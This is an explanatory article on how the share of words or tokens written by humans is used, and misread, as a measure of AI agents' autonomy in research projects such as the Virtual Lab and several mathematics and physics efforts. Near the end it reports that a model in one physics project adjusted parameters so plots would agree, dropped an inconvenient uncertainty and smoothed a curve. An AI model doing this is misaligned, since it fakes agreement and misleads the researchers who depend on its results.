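# Human share of words and tokens as a measure of autonomy in multi-agent AI research

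## What human contribution share is and how it came to be cited

Human contribution share is the fraction of a research project's text that people, rather than AI systems, wrote. Teams that build AI research systems quote it, usually as a very small percentage, to convey how much of the work their software did. The best-known case is the Virtual Lab, a system that researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in San Francisco used to design proteins against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. People wrote about 1% of the words in that project. The number is simple to compute, and readers have interpreted it in several different ways.

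The AI systems involved are agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that take actions toward a goal, such as running code or messaging other agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, a chatbot answers a query, while an agent breaks a goal into steps, calls on databases and other software, and corrects errors as it goes. James Zou, the Stanford computer scientist whose group built the Virtual Lab, told Armitage in an interview (*Agentic AI in biomedical research*, 2026) that a chatbot is like a brain that can think and talk, and that agents add the arms and legs.

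A multi-agent pipeline is a set of agents with different roles that carries a research project through successive stages. The pipeline in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) had six agents. One combined two input papers into a research idea, another turned the idea into testable hypotheses, and the last outlined the final paper. Shared files held the state of the project between stages. Many pipelines also have a lead agent, which receives the human's instructions and delegates work to the others.

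Agents in these pipelines mostly communicate in ordinary written language, and the software stores their messages and those from humans in a transcript. The share is calculated from this transcript, whose length can be measured in words or in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word.

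Write H for the amount of text from humans and A for the amount from agents, both in the same unit. The human contribution share is then

h = H / (H + A)

*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) covers five long working sessions between people and a chat assistant, with no pipeline involved. The user turns contained 9,842 words and the assistant turns 65,663, which gives h = 9,842 / 75,505, or about 13%. The users took half of the turns (424 of 843), so the human share of words can be fairly low even when a person speaks every other time, because language models write at length.

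The formula's second property is that when h is small, its value depends mostly on A. Suppose a person writes 1,000 words and the agents write 99,000, so that h is 1%. If the agents then run longer and write 199,000 words, h falls to 0.5%, even though the person does exactly what they did before.

### Three claims that rest on the figure

People cite a low share in support of at least three claims, and it helps to give each a name.

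The text claim is that the agents wrote most of the text. A low h establishes this directly, provided somebody counted properly.

The involvement claim is that the agents worked with little human involvement. It concerns autonomy, the extent to which a system operates without people, whether or not it does well. Here h is only indirect evidence, because a short message can decide a lot. A supervisor who writes "no, use the other dataset" at twenty turning points has contributed about a hundred words and steered the whole project. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments in which the human produced under 1% of the tokens but most of the messages whose main purpose was an idea or a question.

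The competence claim is that the system could reliably do the work alone. The natural evidence for it is an unaided success rate, the fraction of all attempted tasks that the system completes correctly without intervention. A word count from one successful project does not give that rate.

A log of interventions can support the claim about human involvement without a word count. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs of an autonomous research system, with a log of every intervention. The human set the API key (the credential that lets software call the model), opened the terminal, and did nothing else during the runs. After the start, the research session received only fixed messages from a management agent: 12 to resume after usage limits, 2 to resume after other stops, and 5 that passed on reviews. A reader can check whether any item in that log amounts to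 research advice, which isn't possible with a percentage.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines its subject by whether the system or a human selects the next action within a stage of research, regardless of how much text each produces. Another survey, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), warns that people can mistake the breadth of a pipeline for scientific autonomy, and places each system in the lowest autonomy category consistent with what it has demonstrated. The warning also applies to the human share, h, because a pipeline that covers more stages generates more agent text, so breadth alone lowers h.

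### The Virtual Lab

The project began with a conversation in the spring of 2024. According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, the protein scientist John Pak heard Zou say he wanted more experimental work and introduced himself. Kyle Swanson, a doctoral student in Zou's group, led the study. The team posted a preprint in 2024 and published the study in *Nature* on July 29, 2025.

Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate*, published before the study was peer reviewed, describes in detail how a run proceeds. A human first writes a short prompt defining the lead agent's title, expertise, goal and role. The team called this agent the Principal Investigator, after the head of a university lab. A second prompt states the project, which was to use machine learning to develop antibodies or nanobodies (small proteins that work like antibodies) for the newest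 variant of the virus. It also tells the lead agent to pick three specialists, and the agent picked an immunologist, a machine learning specialist and a computational biologist. The researchers themselves wrote the prompt for a fifth agent, the Scientific Critic, whose role is to find errors in the others' work.

After that, work happens in meetings. The scientist sets each meeting's agenda and number of rounds, and may add questions the agents must answer or papers for them to read. In a team meeting, the specialists respond to the agenda, the critic criticizes their responses, and the lead agent asks follow-up questions for the next round. After the last round, the lead agent writes a summary with a recommendation. An individual meeting has a single agent, with or without the critic, and suits narrower jobs such as writing a piece of code. The team can also run the same meeting several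 times and have the lead agent merge the summaries. In McKinsey's *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*, Zou said that five parallel meetings is usual.

This format largely explains the 1%. The team usually chose three rounds. With three specialists, a critic and a lead agent each writing once per round, one human agenda yields about fifteen agent messages, or about seventy-five across five copies of the discussion. The human share of words would be low even if the discussion were poor.

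The discussion seems to have been good, though. Within a few days the agents had selected existing protein-modeling programs, written code to connect them, and produced 92 nanobody designs. Pak's lab made and tested them, and two bound to recent variants of the virus. Pak called the agents' plans "very well thought out", and the core planning took only one to two hours of discussion, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026).

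People also did quite a lot. They chose the problem, told the agents how much money was available for experiments, wrote the agendas, and did all of the laboratory work. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* describes the budget as the main guideline the team gave consistently after the initial prompt. Zou says the agents also asked for access to particular tools, which the researchers then built in. Pak told The Stanford Daily that the agents don't know what equipment a lab has or what interests its scientists, which leaves the scientists "a lot of interpretation" in choosing which of the agents' recommendations to pursue.

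Zou told Stanford University that the agents chose nanobodies over antibodies from the beginning of their meetings because nanobodies are smaller and therefore easier to model with confidence. Freethink reports that the agents at first resisted choosing and suggested trying both, until the researchers revised the meeting prompt to insist on one. Both accounts can be true. The agents had sensible reasons for picking nanobodies, but they committed to a single option because the researchers required it. That revision was probably about a sentence long, so it would barely register in a word count, even though the rest of the project followed from the choice it forced.

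### How the figure changed in retelling

The word count comes from the team. Zou's lecture slides, *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, include one headed "Words written by different agents", between the description of the meetings and the results. Three published accounts then report a figure of about 1%, but each uses it for a different quantity.

CZ Biohub's version is the closest to h. It reports that the human researchers' words "made up only about 1% of all conversations", which is human words divided by all words in the meetings. CZ Biohub then credits the agents with the vast majority of "discussions, decisions, and analyses". The word count is a fair basis for the claim about discussions but not the one about decisions, since a decision can take one word or a thousand. To measure the agents' share of decisions, someone would have to go through the transcript and record who made each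 one.

A short journal article by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, reports that human involvement accounted for approximately 1% "of the total content generated". Content could include code files, protein sequences, model outputs and laboratory data as well as conversation, and counting them would change both the numerator and the denominator. The sentence also lists laboratory experiments among the human activities that make up the 1%, which can't be right for any count of text, because bench work adds hardly any words to a meeting transcript. Zou told McKinsey that the AI side of the project cost a few hundred dollars and that the laboratory validation was more expensive, so people and their experiments accounted for most of the project's cost.

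The version from Stanford University is the furthest from the original. Zou estimates that he or members of his lab "intervene about 1% of the time". This is an estimated frequency, whereas the other versions are presented as counts. It also describes how the lab works in general, whereas the word count belongs to one project. "Of the time" could mean hours, meetings, or the points at which a person could have stepped in, and the rate depends heavily on which is meant. A scientist writes the agenda for every meeting, so if setting an agenda counts as intervening, a person intervenes in 100% of meetings. Per message, with one agenda to fifteen agent messages, the rate is about 6%. In the chat sessions described earlier, the human share also depends on the unit, with people taking 50% of the turns and writing 13% of the words.

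The word count does not show how long the agents run unattended. It is equally consistent with agents that run unattended for 99 hours out of 100 and with a scientist who reads every summary, thinks for an hour, and types two lines. A reader who sees only the Stanford wording would reasonably picture the unattended agents.

The changes all run from the text claim toward the involvement claim. They don't look like an attempt to mislead, since the three phrases sound alike and a writer in a hurry could easily treat them as synonyms. The surrounding language sometimes goes on to the competence claim. Zou told CZ Biohub that this was "the first demonstration of autonomous AI agents" solving a challenging research problem "from start to finish". Kim and colleagues describe a pipeline "developed entirely by AI agents", and a few paragraphs later call rigorous human oversight indispensable.

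Zou's other interviews are more measured. He described the Virtual Lab to McKinsey as "a human-in-the-loop process". In BioProcess Online's *How CZ Biohub's AI Agents Might Assist Drug Developers Beyond R&D* (2025), he agreed when asked whether a human was still involved at every step. In a podcast with Marx, *AI agents and human scientists*, he described a spectrum along which researchers hand over more autonomy but keep the final quality control. These statements are consistent with the bolder one if "autonomous" means that the agents chose methods within a framework that people had set up and continued to supervise. That meaning is reasonable and close to the one in the *Autonomous Research Agents* survey, but someone who had not read the other interviews would not take "start to finish" to mean that.

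### Criticism, and the case for intervening little

The sharpest public criticism of the word count comes from a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers openly review preprints. The reviewers liked much of the work, including the laboratory validation and the documentation, but said it was unclear how many of the agents' words, which made up 99% of the total, were useful. Some could be padding or fabrication. Excluding such text would reduce the denominator of h. If half of the agents' text were repetition, removing it would roughly double the human share, from 1% to 2%. The agents would still have written nearly all of the text, but the objection undermines the habit of treating 99% of the words as 99% of the contribution.

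The reviewers also noted that a human had to correct errors, including basic problems with reading and writing files and bugs in running the tools, which they took as a sign of limited autonomy. They added that a person had to prompt the pipeline step by step, for example between one protein-modeling program and the next. If so, the agents designed the workflow and wrote most of the code for it, but a person moved the project from stage to stage. These comments concern the 2024 preprint, and the reviewers do not say how many bugs people fixed or how long the fixes took. Still, they agree with Freethink's description, in which the scientist sets up every meeting.

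The rest of the review concerns competence. The preprint covered a single application. The researchers had not compared their results with a simpler alternative, such as giving the same prompts to ChatGPT without agents, so nobody can say what the agents' many words added over a much shorter exchange with one model. They also had not measured how much the output varied from run to run, which leaves it unknown how often the system would produce two working binders.

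Zou has a substantive reason for keeping human input low. He told Stanford University that dictating the agents' methods "really limits their creativity", and that he wanted ideas beyond what he would have thought of himself. This is a sensible way to run the project if the purpose is to find out what the agents come up with, because a scientist who keeps correcting them toward familiar methods would spoil the test. The team still kept control, since people could read and act on the transcript of every meeting.

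But Kim and colleagues write that the team "deliberately minimized" human involvement, so the 1% reflects the team's policy at least as much as the system's abilities. It shows that the researchers could hold back in this project and still get a result worth testing. It can't show that the agents never needed help, and the reviewers' list of bug fixes suggests that they sometimes did. The times when a team meant to stay out but had to step in are much more informative than the overall percentage, and h averages them in with everything else.

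### From a share of text to a degree of autonomy

Conference paperwork has since treated share as autonomy in the same way. In October 2025 Zou and colleagues held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems served as primary authors and as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form on which human co-authors had to classify the human and AI contributions at each of four stages of research, from hypothesis to writing. The four bands were at least 95% human, 50–95% human, 50–95% AI, and at least 95% AI. The classifications were the co-authors' own judgments, not word counts, yet the organizers present the results as levels of "AI involvement, or autonomy".

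Papers in the top AI band at all four stages made up 23.3% of the submissions and 14.9% of the accepted papers. The organizers took this as a sign that better work tended to have more human involvement. They may be right, but 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers is only about seven papers. Papers with mostly AI contribution at every stage also made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%).

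One of the accepted papers, produced by the six-agent pipeline described earlier, shows how such a number comes to be cited outside the form. In a post about the project, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the researchers turn their checklist answers into the statement that their contribution was "only 95% autonomous". They also say that humans selected the ideas, adjusted the prompts during execution, and toned down overoptimistic claims in the write-up. According to the full report, most of the failed experiments ended because a person decided to stop them. Choosing what to work on, when to give up and how much to claim is a large part of a senior scientist's work, yet the 95% figure leaves all of it in the remaining 5%.

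The amount of agent text has grown enormously. In August 2026 a team of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, by Anthropic, puts the output at about six billion tokens. Anthropic supported its description of the run as "largely autonomous" with an account of what people did. According to the companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The proof's correctness rests on Lean, the proof-checking software, and not on any share of words. The human work that mattered most probably went into the collaboration platform, which one of the researchers had designed with colleagues. Earlier attempts had broken down, and the effort succeeded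 after the team switched to this platform. Even if a person had written the agents a 100,000-word book of instructions, about 133,000 tokens, the human share h would still have been roughly 0.002%.

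## How to count the words, and how the rule changes the result

To compute h = H / (H + A), someone has to decide what to count in H and in A. Most of these decisions have a decent argument on either side, and they can change h by a factor of ten or more even when the human does exactly the same things.

In an invented project, a scientist writes 1,500 words to a group of agents over two weeks and the agents write 120,000, so h is 1.2%. Each further row of the table changes one thing about the scientist's setup.

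| What changes | Human words | Agent words | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base case) | 1,500 | 120,000 | 1.2% |
| The software runs three parallel copies of the agents' work | 1,500 | 360,000 | 0.4% |
| The agents are half as wordy | 1,500 | 60,000 | 2.4% |
| The count includes 3,000 words of role files that people wrote beforehand | 4,500 | 120,000 | 3.6% |

The scientist does the same things during the run in every row. Parallel copies and terser agents change how the system runs, while including the role files changes only which words are counted, but a reader who sees only "0.4%" or "3.6%" can't tell which of these produced the figure. Combining terse agents with the role files gives an h of 7.0%, about seventeen times the figure for three parallel copies.

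### Words, tokens, characters or lines

Words are the easiest unit to picture, and any word processor counts them, but they work badly for anything except prose. A function call with five arguments may count as one word or ten, depending on how the program treats brackets and underscores, and written Chinese has no spaces between words. Counting characters avoids both problems because nobody has to decide where a word ends, but hardly anyone can picture how much text 700,000 characters is.

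Tokens have the practical advantage that the software usually records them already, because the companies that provide language models charge by the token. Luthra and colleagues, for instance, gave the human share in their X-ray experiments in tokens. But different models split the same text into different tokens, so a total across several models adds up slightly different units. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system that designs and analyzes psychology experiments with human participants and runs on models from five companies.

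The other drawback is that code, formulas and file paths tend to take more tokens per word than plain English. If the invented project were all prose, switching from words to tokens would not change h, because both the scientist's count and the agents' count would grow by a third. But if a third of the agents' words were code, at three tokens per word, the agents' total would be about 227,000 tokens against the scientist's 2,000, and h would drop from 1.2% to 0.9%.

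Counting lines makes sense only for code and computer-checked proofs, and people count even those in several ways. *Clawristotle*, a project in which AI agents wrote proofs in Lean, lists one proof as 5,061 lines, or 4,087 "normalized", about a fifth less. Anthropic gives the length of its Fermat proof as about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without boilerplate, the repetitive code that a program generates. Leaving out boilerplate seems right if the count should reflect what the agents composed, but two teams are unlikely to define boilerplate the same way.

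### The period and the standing instructions

People may write a good deal before the run that the paper reports. Those words are easy to leave out, because the transcript covers only the run itself, from the first prompt to the result. Suppose the scientist in the example first spent a week trying out prompts, and wrote 2,500 words while the agents wrote 20,000. With that week included, h is 4,000 / 144,000, or 2.8%.

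A team could fairly leave the week of trials out of the count because they spent it learning to use a tool, and the lessons will help with later projects too. But if the run only worked because of those trials, the week is part of what the result required. I expect most teams will count whichever transcript they happened to save.

A project's start and end dates can be disputed, even in a famous case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the timeline in Alpöge's letter starts on October 6, with a result from OpenAI, and ends on November 16. The newsletter by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes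 a *Quanta Magazine* article describing months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The project could reasonably be said to have lasted six weeks or several months, and the word count would differ depending on which period is used.

Standing instructions are the role descriptions, skill files and rules that are written before a run and that the agents read during it. When a person wrote them, they are human text, and they may contain more specific guidance than anything the person types later. The argument for leaving them out of the count is that they are part of the system, like its program code, and that one file may serve a hundred projects.

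Another option is to divide the words in the role files among the projects that use them. If the 3,000 words serve ten projects, 300 count toward each project, and h in the example is 1.5% rather than 3.6%. But the share then falls every time somebody reuses the files, even though the agents in each project received all 3,000 words.

It also isn't always clear who wrote the instructions. In Wehr and colleagues' system, agents develop their own instructions instead of following predetermined ones, so a count by authorship assigns that text to the agents. If a person asks a chatbot to draft a role file and then edits a few sentences, the file doesn't fit well in either the human or the agent count.

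### What counts as agent text

Code is often the main thing the agents make, which is a strong reason to count it. In the psychology studies, the agents wrote an average of 7,696 lines per study. The argument against counting it is that h is supposed to compare contributions to a conversation, and a person who types "fit a mixed-effects model" shouldn't look less involved because the model takes 400 lines to fit. If 40,000 of the agents' words in the example are code, leaving them out raises h to 1.8%.

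Counting code also requires a choice between the final code and all the code that agents wrote along the way. An agent that rewrites a whole file to change one line adds the whole file to the transcript again. The Fermat project gives an idea of the gap, with about six billion tokens of output for 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean is much shorter than that, so most of the output must have been discussion, reasoning, drafts and failed attempts.

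Logs are easier to decide about, and the count should exclude them. When an agent starts a program that prints 100,000 words of progress messages, those words end up in the transcript, and counting them would lower h in the example to 0.7%. Almost the only reason to count them is that separating logs from messages takes work. No one would credit a scientist with writing a log by pressing "run", and the same standard should apply to an agent.

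It is harder to decide whether to count hidden reasoning. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output while often showing users only a summary. One reason to count it is that the model produced the text, which may contain the actual work. But nobody counts what the scientist thought before typing, so counting the reasoning compares the model's thinking and writing with only the scientist's writing. If the agents in the example write two words of hidden reasoning for every visible word, counting those words lowers h to 0.4%, the same as running three copies.

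Agents in a pipeline also forward text to each other. If the lead agent sends the scientist's 1,500 words, unchanged, to four specialists, 6,000 of the agents' 120,000 words are of human origin. Counting by sender leaves h at 1.2%, dropping the duplicates gives 1.3%, and crediting the scientist with every copy gives 6.2%. Dropping duplicates seems the most sensible, but it gets difficult once the lead agent paraphrases. Counting by sender also makes the opposite mistake when a person pastes an error message or some agent's output into the chat, because it records all the pasted text as human writing.

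Discussion among agents should be counted even when it looks like chatter. Wehr and colleagues removed the review agents from one stage at a time and ran a study three times for each stage. For the design, analysis and writing stages, one of the three runs failed completely. Three runs per stage is a tiny sample, and the researchers don't say how often the full system fails. But the outputs of the other runs also got worse in specific ways, such as using regressions that didn't suit the data, so the reviewers' words seem to have affected the quality of the work.

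The same team reran one study five more times, starting after the choice of research question, to check whether the conclusions would hold up, and broadly they did. Such checks are good practice, but at the system's average volumes, counting the reruns would multiply the agents' output more than fivefold. A team that did these checks would therefore report a much lower human share than one that skipped them.

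### Abandoned attempts

Research involves a lot of failure, and agents produce text even when they fail. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) analyzed public records of 24,008 agent runs, using 21 models, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Failed runs used 59.2% of all tokens and accounted for 90.2% of the cost.

If the same proportion held in the invented project, about 71,000 of the agents' 120,000 words would come from failed attempts. Removing those words would raise h from 1.2% to 3.0%.

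Liu and colleagues also report a median of 113 failed tokens per successful one, far more than the roughly one and a half implied by 59.2%. The figures probably differ because the median compares individual tasks, on many of which agents rarely succeeded, while the overall total includes tasks where success was common. Applying the 113-to-1 ratio to the example leaves only about 1,050 agent words, so the scientist's 1,500 words would be 59% of the text.

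These were separate benchmark runs, and dead ends inside a project that eventually succeeds may take up a very different proportion. Liu and colleagues argue that failed experiments are knowledge lost in publishing, and on that view the text about them belongs in the count. It also records real work that the agents did. But including failures means that a system that spends longer on failed attempts gets a lower h. If two pipelines reached the same result from the same 1,500 words of instruction, one directly and the other after ten wrong turns, the second would appear to have needed less human input, which is roughly the opposite of what most readers would want h to show.

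Leaving out failures also has a problem, because someone has to decide what failed, and the agents may have learned from an abandoned analysis which one to run next. Anyone who removes the agents' text about a failed analysis should also remove the human's text about it, including the instruction to stop.

### Text that agents reread

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends it the relevant earlier text each time. The provider charges for this text as input tokens, and the text the model then writes is the output. Bills and usage logs often add the two together. The total is larger than the amount of text the agents wrote because it counts earlier text again with each call.

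The human share for the psychology system varies widely with what is counted. The system used an average of 32.5 million tokens per study, 30.2 million of them input and 2.3 million output. Wehr and colleagues don't give a word count for the human side, so this estimate uses the invented scientist's 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens. The human share would be 0.006% measured against all tokens and 0.085%, fourteen times as much, against output alone. Measured against the finished manuscript of 7,000–8,000 words, it would be about 17%.

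So one set of instructions yields anything from 0.006% to 17%, without any false statement, and the smallest figure is the one that a usage log most readily supplies. (The instructions would also leave out things people did by hand, such as launching the experiment.)

The agents did not write most of their input. The system examined between 1,000 and 3,000 scientific publications per study, all written by other people, and the analysis agents worked through 279 files of raw data generated by participants' responses. Neither the publications nor the data count toward h, which is the human share of the words that humans and agents produced in the project.

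Counting rereading can still be useful, because input tokens cost money and show how much material the agents took into account. But the rule then has to apply to both the scientist's words and the agents' words. Suppose the agents in the example write their 120,000 words as 100 messages of 1,200 words, and the software resends the scientist's instructions and all earlier messages with every call. The agents reread about 5.9 million words of their own text. Adding those to A alone gives an h of 0.02%. But the agents also read the scientist's 1,500 words a hundred times, and adding those 150,000 words to H raises h to 2.4%. That is twice the base case, because the instructions are resent with every call, while each agent message is resent only with the calls that follow it.

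Real systems trim what they resend, so the effect will usually be smaller. A team that counts rereading for the agents but not for the human could still get the human share wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Token volumes also vary within a single system. Across the three psychology studies, the standard deviation of the total was 8.1 million tokens, a quarter of the average, and the analysis stage alone varied by about half. Wehr and colleagues attribute the variation to how complex and difficult each study was. A harder question can therefore lower the human share even if people contribute the same amount.

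### One theorem, two lengths

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of how little length can mean. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics on which Lean proofs build.)

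Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared. Luke Sernau, who is, like Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote it with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems, identically worded, and that it passed every check. Dividing 17 million by 76,000 gives about 224.

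If a person had typed 150 lines of each version, the human share would be 0.0009% of the long one and 0.2% of the short one, even though the mathematics is the same.

Even this ratio depends on the counting rule. The Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the 76,000 lines exclude comments and blank lines, and that the full files have about 113,000. It gives the original as 17.4 million lines, but quotes Sernau's figure of about 15 million, which probably leaves out blank lines too. If so, the fair ratio is about 197 for code alone or 154 for everything, and 224 mixes the two counts. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one. The extra length makes it easier for people to follow, so the shortest text isn't automatically the best one to count.

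The Riemann proof suggests that it is hard to count only the useful text, as the PREreview reviewers seemed to want for the Virtual Lab. Before Sernau's version came out, volunteers tried to shrink the original proof by deleting all the code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's version showed that more than 99% of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, even though nearly all of them were in use. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments.

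The effect of the rewriting also depends on what is counted. The agents' part of the finished text shrank enormously, so any human share of it would rise. But the agents' total in the transcript grew, because Claude wrote all of the new code and documentation on top of everything that had gone into the original. The humans gave direction and advice, according to the project's own description.

Alpöge makes the same point about individual contributions in his account of the original work. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes trying to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy" setting. He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he says Claude suggested that the length of a certain chain of constructions should be the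 square root of X, where X is the length of the sum under study.

This is one participant's recollection, and the events might look more complicated in a transcript. If it is roughly right, his decisive choice of setting would take only a few sentences to express, like the prompt revision that made the Virtual Lab's agents settle on one option. The suggestion he admired most in Claude's work would take one line.

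Human shares can be compared only between projects that count the same unit over the same period and treat instructions, code, reasoning, failures and rereading the same way. The human share was 1% of words in the Virtual Lab and less than 1% of tokens in the X-ray experiments, but without a common counting rule, we can't tell which project had the larger human share.

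## Human input that the transcript does not record

The counting rules in the previous section apply only to saved text. People also choose the problem, build the equipment, read the output and decide which result to publish. This work can take up most of a person's time on a project yet barely change the human share, h.

### Before the run

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model overnight. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and its training code, while the human edits program.md, the plain-text instructions that the agent reads (Karpathy, 2026). Neither changes prepare.py, which prepares the data and scores each attempt.

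Karpathy's agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The 20 changes made training 11% faster when applied to a larger model.

Karpathy suggests starting the agent with an 18-word message that asks it to look at program.md and begin. If the agent writes 200 words per experiment, 700 experiments come to 140,000 words, and h is 0.013%. Adding an instruction file of 1,000 words to the human side raises h to 0.7%, more than fifty times as much. (Both word counts are invented.)

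Even the larger figure leaves out two decisions that Karpathy made in advance. He chose a score that stays comparable when the agent changes the model's design, and he fixed the training time at five minutes. The agent therefore looks for the best model that five minutes of training can produce, and it will discard a change that would only help after an hour. Both decisions take very little code, but they determine what counts as an improvement in all 700 experiments.

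He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, divide an automated project into seven parts: the objective, the instructions, the search, the rules of evidence, the budget, the checking, and the rule for when to release a claim. They argue that in autoresearch the agent takes over much of the search and people remain responsible for the other six. The list helps identify human work that a transcript misses, but it shouldn't be turned into a six-to-one score for human involvement, because all 700 experiments happened in the search.

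Standing instructions can also lead agents to write text, which makes the instructions harder to spot. Station is a software environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. In each time step, called a tick, every agent receives one update and replies once. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) added a Supervisor, which is one of the agents working under a written policy. The Supervisor must hold every other agent to a chosen direction for at least 60 ticks, meet most of them by mail every ten ticks, and reject almost all requests to switch early. It must not suggest research directions.

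A full run of 300 ticks can include about a hundred of these meetings. In each one, the Supervisor enforces a rule from the researchers' policy, but its messages count as agent text. If a person had sent the same messages, most readers would call the project closely managed. Du and Chung accurately report that no human intervened during the runs, but people had already written their supervision into the policy.

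The researchers also wrote eleven reflection prompts. Every 50 ticks, each agent must answer one of them by reviewing its own work as an outside human expert would. On a task about how a game-playing AI forms plans, Station's agents rediscovered 75.8% of a published paper's findings with the Supervisor and the reflection prompts, and 57.9% without them. This comparison covers one task, with three runs on each side. It removed both mechanisms at once, so it can't separate the effect of the Supervisor's policy from that of the prompts. The policy and the prompts together come to roughly 3,000 words, or 4,000 tokens, against about 8 million tokens of output per run. Their share is 0.05% if the count includes standing instructions and zero if it doesn't.

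People also supplied Station's research questions and materials. The agents recovered 75.8% and 70.4% of the findings on the two rediscovery tasks where people provided an already trained model to study, and 41.9% on a third where the agents had to train the networks themselves. The tasks also differ in other ways. Du and Chung report that on the third task the agents often drifted into improving the networks' memory scores, although the original paper was about how the networks store and forget information. Agents have less room to drift in this way when they are given an already trained model.

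On another task, the researchers suggested some general directions, including testing how sensitive the results were to training settings. The agents' first reported finding was about a training setting. They may well have looked there anyway, but a suggestion of a few words could have led them there.

### During the run

Experiments on physical objects need equipment. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Japan where agents study tiny defects in diamond, which respond to microwave pulses and can be read out with a laser. The agents chose to investigate how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response to every pulse sequence up to a given length. The agent acting as principal investigator proved that sequences of up to L pulses require L² + 1 measurements,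 or ten when L is 3. The agents then designed and ran an experiment whose results supported the predictions.

The agents seem to have made the choice themselves. The principal investigator agent rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. When the same ideas kept coming back, a manager agent added them to a list of excluded topics, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

The human researchers assembled the apparatus, described what it could do, and set limits such as the maximum voltage and power. A safety agent applied those limits and had to approve the experimental design before any measurement. A voltage limit is a single number, so it adds almost nothing to a word count. The apparatus adds nothing, but it helped determine the question, because proposals could be rejected if the laboratory had no feasible way to test them. The agents had a real choice of question, but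 the instructions also confined them to questions in machine learning or information science in which physics was essential.

People can also affect a run by accident. At 11:48 on the morning of the first main measurement, the signal jumped by 2.9% when a lab member switched on the room lights. The signal had already been drifting for hours, and the run failed two of its controls. The principal investigator agent therefore classified the result as inconclusive, even though it matched the predictions, and the agents redesigned the measurement. A transcript of messages would include the light switch only if someone mentioned it.

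A supervisor also spends time reading, and the best record of that comes from Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard. In the last two weeks of December 2025 he guided Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, through a calculation in particle physics that became a published preprint. Schwartz, in *Vibe physics*, set himself strict rules. He could give the model only text prompts, and he could not edit its files or paste in calculations of his own. Nearly all of his instructions were therefore in writing, which should make h about as informative as it ever gets. He reports these totals:

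| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sessions with Claude | 270 |
| Messages | 51,248 |
| Input tokens | about 27.5 million |
| Output tokens | about 8.6 million |
| Drafts of the paper | 110 |
| Human oversight | about 50–60 hours |

He doesn't report how many words he typed, but the hours set a ceiling. At 40 words a minute for 55 hours without a break, he would have typed 132,000 words, or 176,000 tokens. Measured against 8.6 million tokens of output, h would be about 2%. He could not have pushed it much higher however closely he supervised the work. (The message count can't be mostly his either, since 51,248 messages in 55 hours is one every four seconds.)

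Schwartz spent much of that time reading and checking. He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. In one plot it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the variations looked too large, and then smoothed the curve. The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then sent an 18-word prompt that began "Your collinear sector is wrong", and Claude worked out the new formula itself. Those 18 words are about 0.0003% of the output, but he needed the hours of checking to know what to write.

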